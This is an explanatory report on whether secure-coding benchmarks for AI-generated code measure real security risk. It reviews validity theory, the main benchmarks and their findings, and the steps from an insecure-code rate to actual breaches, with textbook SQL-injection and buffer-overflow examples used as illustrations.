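# Whether secure-coding benchmarks measure real security risk from AI-generated code

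## What secure-coding benchmarks measure and what makes a measurement valid

A secure-coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks and a procedure for deciding whether each answer is secure. Researchers give the tasks to a language model and report how often the programs it writes contain a security flaw. People use the scores to compare models, to check whether newer models write safer code than older ones, and, more loosely, to judge how risky it is to let a model write software.

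That last use goes well beyond what anyone observes in the test. A benchmark score describes short programs that nobody deploys, while attacks happen to deployed software that outsiders can reach. Whether the score is evidence about those attacks is a question of measurement. Psychologists worked on such questions long before language models existed, because they too had to infer something hidden, such as anxiety or intelligence, from answers to a limited number of test items.

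### One item from prompt to score

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested Copilot, the code-completion assistant that GitHub had released that June, on a web page that lets people unsubscribe from mailing lists. They wrote a Python program with a piece missing and had Copilot fill in the code that takes the visitor's email address and removes it from a database.

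Databases take instructions in a language called SQL. The easiest way to write an instruction in Python is to join the text `DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '`, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. This works with an ordinary email address. But if a visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the input closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true for every row, so the database deletes everyone's subscription. The safe version sends the instruction and the address to the database separately, so the database treats the address as plain data whatever it contains.

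A *weakness* is a type of coding mistake. The MITRE organisation numbers these types in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where SQL injection, which means building a query out of untrusted text, is CWE-89. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a particular program that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is the input or program that uses it, here the string with the stray quotation mark. If the unsubscribe page belonged to a released product and somebody reported the flaw, it could get its own identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Engineers call a flaw listed there a *CVE*, and many CVEs in different products are instances of CWE-89. The code a model writes for a benchmark has no CVE because nobody releases it.

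The *oracle* is testers' name for the procedure used to decide whether an output is secure. Pearce and colleagues mostly used CodeQL, a GitHub tool for *static analysis*, which searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. CodeQL reports a query built by joining strings as CWE-89. Where the tool had no usable rule for a weakness, they read the programs themselves. In a *dynamic test*, the tester instead runs the page, sends it the malicious string, and checks whether the other subscriptions are still there. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) used dynamic tests from the CWEval benchmark, which has one set of tests that checks whether a function works and another that attacks it. Both kinds of oracle make mistakes.

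A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers draw many answers and compute a rate. Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot for 25 completions per scenario and threw out duplicates and programs that would not compile. For the unsubscribe page, 12 programs remained, and CodeQL flagged 8 of them. In two other SQL scenarios, it flagged 12 of 25 programs for a function that stores a text message and 13 of 20 for a page for buying stock. Pooling the programs gives 33 of 57, or 58%, while averaging the three rates gives 60%. The gap can be larger when some tasks yield many usable programs and others few. Counting only the completion that Copilot ranked first changes the order of the scenarios. The message function had the lowest rate of the three, but it was the only one whose top-ranked completion CodeQL flagged, which is presumably why Pearce and colleagues describe it as Copilot's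 worst.

These numbers depend on several decisions about what to count. The oracle checked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted, so a login page with a sound query and badly stored passwords would pass the SQL test. A program that updated a record when the prompt called for deleting it could still count as secure, because Pearce and colleagues did not check whether the code worked. They also counted a program as secure when Copilot built a dangerous query string but stopped before using it, to avoid overstating the problem. They did not try to exploit anything, so their word "vulnerable" means, in this report's terms, that the program contains the weakness. Whether an attacker could use it depends on the surrounding system, which the experiment did not include.

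### The 40% figure

Pearce and colleagues collected 1,689 programs across their 89 scenarios and found that about 40% of the programs were vulnerable. They describe the study as the first systematic look at the security of machine-generated code, and later papers still cite the 40% figure.

The 40% figure combines three experiments. The largest used 54 scenarios covering 18 weaknesses from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous, and 44% of its 1,084 programs were vulnerable. In the second, which used 17 versions of a single SQL prompt, 37% of 407 programs were vulnerable. The third produced 198 programs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and 28% were vulnerable. Results also varied by language within the largest experiment, where 50% of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of those in Python. The overall figure therefore depends on the mixture of tasks the researchers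 chose, and another reasonable mixture would have changed it by several percentage points. The researchers also designed each scenario so that a naive working answer could contain the weakness. This is a sensible way to study weaknesses, but it means the 40% applies to tasks where a known security mistake is possible. Most of a developer's ordinary work doesn't involve such tasks, so the share of flawed code there could be much lower, but these experiments don't measure how much lower.

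The Copilot of 2021 was a technical preview built on a descendant of GPT-3, and researchers have since changed both the tasks and the oracles. CWEval tests function and security on the same program. BaxBench has models write complete server applications and then attacks the ones that work. SEC-bench builds its tasks from real CVE reports. Santos de Moura and colleagues drew 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks from each of 32 models. For the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test still ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Comparing those percentages with the 40% from 2021 would not measure five years of progress, because the tasks, languages and oracles differ, and the 2021 figure includes programs that may not have worked.

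### Measuring something nobody can observe

Pearce and colleagues reported that CodeQL flagged 33 of 57 programs. The meaning of that count is clear, but the conclusion that Copilot *tends to write insecure code* is open to dispute, because a tendency can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from outputs.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the main new idea of an American Psychological Association committee on which they served. In the early 1950s, the committee was working out what evidence a psychological test needs before publication. A *construct* is an attribute that the tester postulates and assumes to show up in test performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that testers need such evidence whenever no external criterion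 and no agreed body of test content fully defines what they want to measure. This applies to secure coding, because there is no complete list of the code that models will have to write and no record of harm good enough to define a model's tendency to write insecure code.

Cronbach and Meehl's worked example applies fairly well to benchmarks. In it, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Saying that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat over exams. If the test also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of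 expected relations around a construct its *nomological network*. An interpretation of a test is justified when predictions drawn from that network keep coming true.

For code generation, part of such a web would be that a model trained on flawed code should score worse than the same model trained on clean code. Insecure code in the prompt should also lead a model to write more of it, because language models continue text in the manner of what came before. Pearce and colleagues tested this second prediction with a variant of the unsubscribe page. CodeQL flagged none of 18 programs when an unrelated but secure database function was placed above the gap, and 17 of 18 when the added function was open to SQL injection. This result gives some support for reading the score as a measure of something real about how the model writes, but it covers only one weakness and one prompt. Cronbach and Meehl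 warned against simply declaring a test "valid" and wanted the degree of validity stated as definitely as the evidence allows.

One form of evidence for validity is *content validity*, which is whether the items cover the whole property in the right proportions. Testers establish it by defining the universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, frames the practical question for AI evaluations as whether a test covers its full subject or only the part that is easy to score. *Asleep at the Keyboard* favors the easily scored part to some extent. It left out seven of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses because its experimental setup could not handle them, and it took 28 of its 54 scenarios from CodeQL's own examples and documentation, which are naturally cases that CodeQL can judge.

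*Criterion validity* is a test's agreement with an independently measured outcome. For example, researchers could rank ten models by their insecure-code rates and, a year later, count the vulnerabilities in software that each had helped to write. This would test *predictive* validity because the outcome comes after the test. If both were measured at about the same time, it would test *concurrent* validity. Most readers who care about real risk want this kind of evidence, but it is hard to get. Cronbach and Meehl also recognized that the criterion may be no better than the test. The number of reported vulnerabilities, for instance, depends on how many people look for them. In Cronbach and Meehl's example of a test that overcame this problem, people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of warmth, then made it the standard instead. No secure-coding benchmark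 yet has a claim to replace its criterion in this way.

Validity also depends on how a benchmark's scores relate to those of other tests. *Convergent validity* means that a test agrees with other tests of the same property, so two secure-coding benchmarks with different tasks and different oracles would rank models in much the same order. *Discriminant validity* means that a test's results differ from those of tests of other properties, the obvious one here being general programming skill. Santos de Moura and colleagues report a case that shows how hard the two are to separate. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were both working and secure rose by about as much. Someone looking only at the second number would see a large gain in security, though part of that gain comes from more programs working.

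Cronbach and Meehl offer a rough way to calculate this kind of overlap. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. If a creativity test correlates .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity is defined as unrelated to that knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, the relevant portion can tentatively be put at 36% or more. The relevant portion would then lie between 36% and 84%, a range they acknowledge is wide. It is too wide to base a safety policy on, but more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

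Agreement between tests can also mislead. Caban points out that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted signal. For example, two analysers that share a faulty rule will produce the same wrong rate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied a standard statistical model for extracting the abilities behind many scores to a large set of leaderboard results, and found that the dominant "ability" looked like a stand-in for the size of the language model. Two secure-coding benchmarks could therefore correlate simply because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Their correlation is informative about security only after adjusting for general ability.

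### Too little of the property, or too much of something else

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued that these forms of evidence cannot substitute for one another, which implies that good coverage in a benchmark does not make up for having no outcome data. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1994) called the division of validity into separate and substitutable types fragmented and incomplete, and proposed a single concept that also includes the consequences of using a score. In his account, a test can go wrong in two basic ways, both described in the textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats*. The test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or something other than the construct may influence the scores (construct-irrelevant variance).

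The SQL item clearly suffers from underrepresentation, since a model could pass every CWE-89 scenario and still write a settings page that anyone can open without logging in. Pearce and colleagues did test for missing login checks in other scenarios, but they excluded weaknesses that can be recognised only by looking beyond a single file. A good score on their test therefore doesn't show that a model avoids those weaknesses.

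Irrelevant influences are harder to spot, because a score doesn't show whether they affected it. Pearce and colleagues tested seventeen versions of the SQL prompt, starting with a control and then changing one thing at a time. CodeQL flagged 6 of 25 programs from the control version. Misspelling words in the comments and function names raised the count to 13 of 23. Naming the paper's lead author as the author of the file raised it to 11 of 24. Replacing spaces with tabs raised it to 9 of 25, as did replacing the word "remove" with "delete" in a comment. Adding a note that somebody had already fixed an SQL injection flaw raised it to 12 of 25.

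Some of these differences are probably noise. With 25 independent samples and a true rate of 30%, one standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a difference between counts of 6 and 9 is very weak evidence of a real difference. The effect of the misspellings is harder to attribute to chance, although an occasional outlier is expected among sixteen comparisons. Pearce and colleagues do not dwell on the most striking comparison, which is between their control prompt and the original unsubscribe scenario. The control prompt was a shortened version of that scenario and set much the same task, but the rate fell from 67% (CodeQL had flagged 8 of 12) to 24%.

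Whether all of that variation is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. The effect of secure or insecure neighbouring code seems to be part of the construct, since real projects contain both and a model that copies its surroundings will do so at work. The lead author's name is irrelevant. Misspellings are harder to classify, because developers do misspell things, and a model that writes worse code when they do has a real defect. A score based on only one wording of each task is indefensible, because the effect of the wording cannot be separated from the result.

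Training can also make benchmark scores hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl borrow a distinction about coaching: a rise in pupils' test scores is evidence for the test if coaching has improved their thinking, but evidence against it if their schoolwork hasn't changed. Similarly, training a model on database exercises may teach it to handle databases safely everywhere or only to recognise the exercises, and its benchmark score rises in both cases.

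Broadening what a benchmark covers can make its results depend more on things other than security. Asking the model to write a whole application tests logins, file handling and other features that a single function leaves out, but it also requires long instructions and creates more chances to fail for reasons unrelated to security. A short function isolates the security flaw but covers very little.

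### How benchmark papers argue for validity

Researchers who build language-model benchmarks usually don't do all of this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how much of it they do. The team started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

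Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure. Nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested, so only about two in five papers had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it should. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with another benchmark of a similar property, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of most of these papers cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

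These percentages are rough estimates, despite their decimals. One reviewer coded most papers alone, and on the 46 papers that two people read, their chance-corrected agreement averaged a moderate .52. The conference filter also excludes benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Only 5.7% of the papers concerned code generation, so the review describes practices in the wider field, and secure-coding papers might be better or worse.

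Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist for benchmark developers. They recommend that developers define the property they want to measure, measure only that property, and assemble a representative set of tasks. Developers should also acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. The remaining parts are to compare models with proper statistics, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim to construct validity. Each part includes specific steps, such as keeping a set of tasks private or checking whether failures come from something other than the target property. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask developers to explain any they skip.

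*Asleep at the Keyboard* predates the checklist and does fairly well on parts of it. Pearce and colleagues define exactly what they count as vulnerable, and they measured sensitivity to wording when few others did. The paper does less well on reuse and contamination. More than two thirds of the scenarios for the 18 software weaknesses came from public CodeQL material or MITRE entries, and Copilot was trained on public GitHub code. Its training data may therefore have included some of the examples, possibly with their corrected versions.

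A valid secure-coding benchmark first needs a careful definition of "insecure". The word can mean that the code matches a catalogued pattern, that a particular attack on it succeeds, or that its users are likely to come to harm. A benchmark that accurately detects catalogued patterns may still be a poor measure of likely harm to users.

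## Stating what a benchmark score is supposed to show

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so a single test can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's approach to machine learning, and its first instruction is to specify the conclusion the score is meant to support. People commonly draw at least four different conclusions from secure-coding scores.

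### Four claims and the evidence they need

The most modest claim is that a model writes insecure code in some percentage of a benchmark's tasks. Supporting it requires a reliable oracle, repeated samples and a record of the prompts and settings. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports a result of this kind for six coding agents, which are models that read files, run commands and edit a project over many steps. The best agent produced code that was both working and secure on 25% of 450 tasks. The other 75% may include programs that did not work. The tasks also come from 150 real vulnerabilities, so each one concerns a place where a programmer has already made a mistake. The paper also questions whether anyone should deploy such code without careful review. This advice is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about deployment, which the benchmark did not test.

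To claim that one model is safer than another, testers must give both models the same tasks, prompts and oracle, and estimate how much of the difference is due to chance. They must also specify which weaknesses and programming languages the claim covers. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models were safer overall, but the newest proprietary models had become worse on some memory and integer weaknesses. They also found that the same weakness carries very different risks in different languages. A team that writes C could therefore get less secure code by switching to the model with the better average score.

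Showing that a model is safer than a human developer requires results from humans on the same tasks. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, ran 15 open-weight models on some of the Python scenarios from *Asleep at the Keyboard* and found the targeted weakness in 10% to 37% of the valid programs. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether humans would do better. Comparing those rates with the flaws in finished human software would not answer the question, because finished software has usually gone through some testing and review, and the scenarios are designed to elicit mistakes. Anyone claiming that a model is safer must also specify which humans they mean, because a student, a security specialist and a developer working with an assistant may perform quite differently. User studies provide some of the human results needed.

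Finally, someone may claim that using a model raises the number of breaches, which is a causal claim about organisations. Testing it would require counting breaches over time at companies that adopted the model and at similar companies that did not. Adoption may change how much software a company releases, who writes it and how carefully anyone reads it, and a benchmark score measures none of those changes.

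### What a model does, what it can do, and what it can attack

A score also depends on whether the prompt asks for security. CWEval's prompts describe an operation with security implications but don't mention security, so its results show what a model does by default. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested BRACE, a method that adds guidance about the relevant risks to the prompt. On BaxBench's server applications, BRACE gave the best balance of function and security among the methods compared, with a modest loss of working code. A default score can therefore understate how securely a model can write code when given such guidance.

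*SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, tests models' understanding of secure-coding principles with fixed-answer questions, separately from the code they write. A model could explain SQL injection correctly and still build a query by joining strings when asked for an unsubscribe page. Which score matters depends on how the model is used. If a company adds security guidance to every request, scores obtained with that guidance are more relevant. If its developers just ask for features, the score without guidance is closer to their situation.

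Secure-coding benchmarks don't measure a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimate what scores on two benchmarks of that ability imply for the number of attackers and their success. A higher score on those benchmarks suggests more harm, whereas a higher rate of secure, working code on a secure-coding benchmark should suggest less.

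### The chain from score to harm

The distance between a score and a breach is easier to see as a product:

expected loss = *N* × *v* × *s* × *e* × *a* × *L*

- *N* is the number of pieces of generated code that developers accept.
- *v* is the share of those pieces that are vulnerable, in the loose sense of containing a weakness.
- *s* is the share of the vulnerable pieces that survive review and scanning.
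- *e* is the share of the survivors that an attacker can reach and exploit once the software is deployed.
- *a* is the share of the exploitable flaws that somebody attacks.
- *L* is the average loss per attack.

Risk analysts use similar formulas for AI-assisted attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, multiplies exposure, the volume of attacks, the probability of success and the harm per successful attack.

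In this example with invented numbers, developers accept 1,000 pieces of code from model A and 2,000 from model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted pieces | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Insecure-code rate | 40% | 30% |
| Vulnerable pieces | 400 | 600 |
| Left after review, which catches half | 200 | 300 |
| Exploitable once deployed (5% of those left) | 10 | 15 |

Model B has the better score and leaves 50% more exploitable flaws, because developers accept twice as much of its code.

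A benchmark estimates only *v* for its own tasks. In real use, *v* is an average over everything developers ask for, weighted by how often they ask for it. If 40% of programs were vulnerable on tasks that invite a weakness, and one request in ten was for such a task, those tasks would contribute 4 percentage points to the overall rate. The rate also depends on how developers phrase their requests, as it did with Copilot. Vallez and colleagues gave one model two nearly identical requests for a web page that greets the visitor by name. All 25 programs written for the first request were vulnerable, and none of the 25 written for the second were.

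Benchmarks that run attacks give some information about *e*. BaxBench starts each application in an isolated environment and sends it real requests, so a successful exploit there is better evidence than a suspicious line of code. But the isolated environment leaves out what surrounds the application at a particular company, such as a firewall or a login page. *SoK* notes that real projects involve larger networks of dependencies, in-house programming interfaces, deployment constraints and changing threats.

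Uncertainty about the factors a benchmark leaves out can easily be larger than the difference it measures. Suppose an analyst knows each of the other five factors only to within a factor of two. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the product would be wrong by a factor of 32. If they were independent, a typical error would still be nearly a factor of five. By comparison, insecure-code rates of 40% and 30% differ by a factor of 1.33. Secure-coding scores come with no estimate of this uncertainty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates it by asking experts for a range of values for each factor, then drawing from those ranges many times in a simulation to produce a distribution of possible losses.

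Published figures can't simply fill the gaps. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) found evidence of attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 catalogued vulnerabilities, or 6.4%, between July 2016 and December 2022. That percentage isn't a value for *a*, because it describes publicly reported flaws in released products, while *a* covers flaws that may sit unreported in a company's own software. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why multiplying such figures fails even when every figure is sound. Two findings can be combined only if the second study starts from what the first reached a conclusion about, with the same population, conditions, outcome and period, or if somebody has separately justified the step between them. It isn't enough that a benchmark of single functions, a study of reviewers reading human code and a survey of attacks on released products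 all concern "vulnerabilities".

### What the product leaves out

The formula is a simplification, mainly because it treats the factors as independent, when a change in the insecure-code rate can also change the share of flaws that survive review. In the example, review catches 200 of model A's 400 vulnerable pieces of code. If the developer trained model A to avoid exactly those 200 mistakes, its insecure-code rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but the other 200 flaws would still get through and the company would still have 10 exploitable ones. This could plausibly happen when a benchmark uses CodeQL as its oracle and the company also scans its code with CodeQL, because the flaws that count towards the score are then the ones the company was most likely to catch anyway.

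Reviewers who get twice as much code may read each piece less carefully. The volume of code can also affect attacks. Vallez and colleagues point out that if every phrasing of a common request reliably produces the same vulnerability, attackers can anticipate it. One exploit might then work against many companies, which makes each copy of the flaw more attractive to attackers than it would be alone.

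Attackers also choose their targets, so a flaw's chance of being attacked depends on the loss it would cause. For example, ten exploitable flaws might include one in a payment system, where an attack would cost $1 million, and nine in minor tools, where an attack would cost $10,000 each. If attackers pick one of the ten at random, the expected loss is $109,000. If they pick the payment system, the loss is $1 million, even though the average loss per flaw and the share of flaws attacked are the same in both cases. Losses from separate flaws don't always add up either, because a second route into the same database may give an attacker nothing new.

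### Exploitability

The 5% in the example stands for a property that testers find hard to judge from code alone. A flaw may be in a part of the program that no outsider's input can reach. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, give the example of an analyser that reports a possible SQL injection on a path the program can never take. They reviewed papers on 246 static analysers and found that only 11.8% claimed to have found an exploitable vulnerability. This figure shows how seldom anyone checks, but it can't serve as an estimate of *e* because it is a share of papers rather than flaws, and many researchers may never have tried an exploit.

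Even among reachable flaws of the same type, some are far more useful to an attacker than others. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) shows this with a short C program that removes a 40-byte header from a message and copies the rest into a 256-byte buffer in memory. An attacker controls both the message and its stated length. If the stated length is under 40 bytes, the subtraction wraps around to a number close to 2<sup>64</sup>, and the program crashes when it tries to copy that many bytes. If the stated length is over 296 bytes, the program never sets the size of the copy and uses a value left in memory, which is the first eight bytes of the attacker's message. The attacker can then write up to 40 bytes of chosen data past the end of the buffer, enough to take over the program. Both mistakes are buffer overflows, and a benchmark that counts weaknesses by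 type would give them equal weight.

Lacombe and Bardin measure this difference as *control*. Their tool works out which values an attacker can give to quantities such as the size and position of a write, then weights those values by how dangerous they are. On 12 real vulnerabilities with published severity scores, the weighted measure matched the researchers' manual rating of low, medium or high every time, while the published scores matched it in six cases. The researchers also chose the weights, which makes this agreement weaker evidence for the measure. They say that exploitability also depends on factors other than control, such as how reliably an attacker can trigger the flaw.

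Measured exploitation rates vary with the code that researchers attack. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) attacked Python code that had passed static analysis. It confirmed an exploit for 5.4% of samples from SecurityEval, a hand-curated benchmark of code-generation tasks, but for 33.7% and 28.6% of samples from two collections of adversarial or deliberately vulnerable code. The paper warns against using its combined rate to predict how often code from realistic tasks would be exploitable.

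### Severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual scale for the severity of a vulnerability, and runs from 0 to 10. Its Base metrics cover features of the flaw itself. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, those in the current version include the privileges an attacker needs, whether a user has to do something, and the effect on the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Other metrics adjust the score for current threats and for a particular organisation. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database assesses only the Base metrics and uses worst-case values for missing details, so a vulnerability published with no details gets a 10.

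A vulnerability's severity does not determine whether anyone will attack it. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), 13 of 600 vulnerabilities from Microsoft's monthly security updates were known to have been exploited, and 12 of those 13 had CVSS severity scores above 7. A separate system, which estimates the chance of exploitation in the next month, gave poor advance warning. Fewer than 20% of the known exploited vulnerabilities the paper studied had received an estimate above 50% before they appeared in the official catalogue of exploited flaws.

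Severity can still change which model looks safer. Vallez and colleagues could not calculate a proper CVSS score for generated snippets, because nobody knows how a snippet will be deployed. Instead, they gave each weakness a typical score based on recent CVEs of the same type, then combined it with how often a model produced the weakness and how likely people were to phrase the request that way. Lower is better on the resulting scale, and each additional point means a doubling. Of seven models, CodeLlama 70B had the highest share of vulnerable programs, 32%, but the best severity-weighted score, 3.9, and many of its flaws were the least severe type tested. CodeLlama 34B had a lower share, 24%, but the worst weighted score, 4.9.

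CodeLlama 70B leads only slightly, since two other models scored 4.0, and the result is based on 17 prompts. The typical scores are also rough, because one type of weakness can produce both trivial and disastrous vulnerabilities, and Vallez and colleagues acknowledge that reported CVEs tend to be more serious. Their result still shows that ranking models by insecure-code rate gives every flaw equal weight.

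### Is a lower rate good whatever happens downstream?

If nothing else changes, fewer insecure programs are better, even if nobody can say how much better. In the formula, lowering *v* lowers the product whenever the other factors are above zero. Reviewers also have fewer flaws to find and fix. A team choosing between two models for the same job can therefore reasonably prefer the one that writes fewer insecure programs, provided the models produce similar kinds of flaws and equally useful code.

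A better score is weaker evidence of lower risk when other things change with it. The model may have learned to avoid only the mistakes that scanners catch, or it may now make a few severe mistakes instead of many mild ones. A company might also review less code because of a good score. If the insecure-code rate fell from 40% to 30% but the share of flaws surviving review rose from 50% to 70%, slightly more flaws would remain than before.

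However, higher volume does not always make a model riskier. The comparison between A and B assumed that the extra 1,000 pieces from model B were additional software. If the company instead needs 2,000 pieces either way, developers who use model A have to write the other 1,000 by hand. If 20% of that hand-written code is vulnerable, then with the same review and the same 5%, it adds five exploitable flaws and brings A's total to 15, the same as B's. If the developers' rate is above 20%, the company is safer with model B. The comparison therefore also depends on how often people write insecure code in the same work, which neither model's score measures.

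## Choosing the weaknesses and prompts to test

An insecure-code rate is an average over the requests in a benchmark, so the choice of requests partly determines the result. Testers decide which weaknesses to include, how many requests each one gets, and how to word those requests. They also need some assurance that the model did not see the requests in training.

### Items mined from open-source code

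Pearce and colleagues assembled their scenarios by hand, which limits how many languages and weaknesses a small team can cover. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta automated the work in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (2023). They ran their own static analyser over a large body of open-source code and collected places where one of its rules matched. The rules cover 50 weaknesses in eight programming languages.

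Suppose a rule matches a C program's call to `strcpy`, which copies text into a block of memory without checking that the text fits. For an *autocomplete* item, Bhatt and colleagues give the model under test the ten lines before the call and ask it to continue. For an *instruct* item, they have a language model turn the insecure line and the code around it into a written request, for instance to parse a CSV file in C. The model under test receives only that request. It passes an item if the analyser finds nothing wrong with its answer. Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, about 30% of the answers failed.

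Bhatt and colleagues argue that their method is broader than hand-written benchmarks, uses real code, and can easily add newly identified weaknesses. They also say that the analyser looks for insecure coding practices, not specific vulnerabilities. Their claim to realism is only partly right because, although the code is real, no developer typed the requests, and a programmer's coding assistant would often see much more of the project than ten lines.

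*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the CWEval benchmark, argues that this leaves the task unclear. A few preceding lines of code give little guidance, and the model-written summaries are often vague and may be inaccurate. A request to parse a CSV file, for example, has many good answers, and most of them don't involve the operation that the original programmer got wrong. A model can therefore pass without making the security decision being tested, or even by writing code that does nothing. Conversely, if a summary mentions that the original program used `strcpy`, a model that follows the summary will fail.

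Peng and colleagues also report that CyberSecEval's analyser still flags only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 insecure samples, because the excerpts contain syntax errors and lack the code they depend on. On the other samples, a model could apparently repeat the insecure code word for word and pass. Bhatt and colleagues say they built the analyser to handle incomplete code, so the two teams disagree about how well it does this.

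For CWEval, Peng and colleagues wrote tasks with precisely specified inputs and outputs. Each task has at least two working reference answers, one secure and one insecure, which show that a working answer can fail the task and that passing doesn't require giving up the requested function. Writing and checking tasks this way keeps the benchmark small. The benchmark also avoids outside libraries as far as possible, while real projects use them heavily.

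The way CyberSecEval's items were selected may have produced one of its main findings, that models with better coding ability wrote insecure code more often. Bhatt and colleagues measured code quality with BLEU, a score for how closely one text matches another, by comparing each answer with the original code. That code is insecure, because items were selected for containing insecure code. A model that repeats the original line scores higher on quality and lower on security, so the two scores would tend to move in opposite directions even if stronger models were no more prone to writing insecure code in general. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that stronger models learn insecure practices more thoroughly from their training data. They may be right, but this comparison can't separate that explanation from the effect of using insecure code as the reference.

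### Selecting for failure

Every CyberSecEval item comes from a place where a programmer wrote code that the analyser flagged. This is an efficient way to find test cases, but it rules out a comparison with people, who failed every item by construction. Suppose programmers make a certain mistake in one of every five places where it is possible. The benchmark includes only the places where they made it, but if other programmers rewrote those functions, they might again get about one in five wrong. A model that fails 30% of the items could therefore be doing worse than people, even though all the human code in the benchmark is insecure. The benchmark also has no items for mistakes that only models make.

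Testers can instead keep only the prompts on which a model fails. For *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python tasks, each covering one to three of 12 risky areas, such as database access and running shell commands. They kept a task only if a small model could write a working answer and at least one of two static analysers flagged GPT-4o mini's answer. When the analysers found nothing, the language model rewrote the task to invite riskier choices, without mentioning security, and the researchers repeated the checks. From 298 combinations of areas, they ended up with 101 tasks, only four of which had needed this rewriting.

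Two models not used in the selection then attempted the tasks. Bandit, one of the analysers, flagged problems in 90% of one model's answers and 95% of the other's. On tasks dropped because the small model could not solve them, it flagged 70% and 73%. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues want tasks that models usually fail because they study ways of making generated code safer, and an easy benchmark would leave no room for improvement. But failure rates of 90% and 95% would be badly misleading as a description of ordinary use.

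Selecting items with an analyser also limits the kinds of flaw that can appear. Four weaknesses account for 61% of RiskyPy's findings. Missing authorisation checks never appear, although authorisation was among the 12 areas. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues think this is because an analyser's general rules can't recognise a missing check in a single script.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in their benchmark, CyberSecEval. All its written requests are in English, and the model answers only once, with no later rounds to refine the code. It is hard to say whether leaving out later rounds raises or lowers the score, because a developer might use them to ask for a repair or for a feature that introduces a new flaw.

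### Four weaknesses in four languages

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has published results from a much narrower benchmark since July 2025. It has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). Each task is a single function in which a comment replaces some of the code. The model writes the missing code, and Veracode's scanner checks the result for the weakness that the task targets.

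Besides SQL injection, the tasks cover weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Weak cryptography is the use of an algorithm that attackers can break. In *cross-site scripting*, a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralising it, so an attacker's text can run as code in other people's browsers. In *log injection*, a program writes untrusted text to its log without filtering it, which lets an attacker forge entries.

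Veracode chose these four weaknesses for three reasons, according to its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025). All four belong to important classes in the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of web-application risks. A plain description of the task leaves the model free to write either secure or insecure code. Veracode's scanner also identifies all four accurately. The company left out flaws in handling file paths because a model cannot know which paths are legitimate in a given application.

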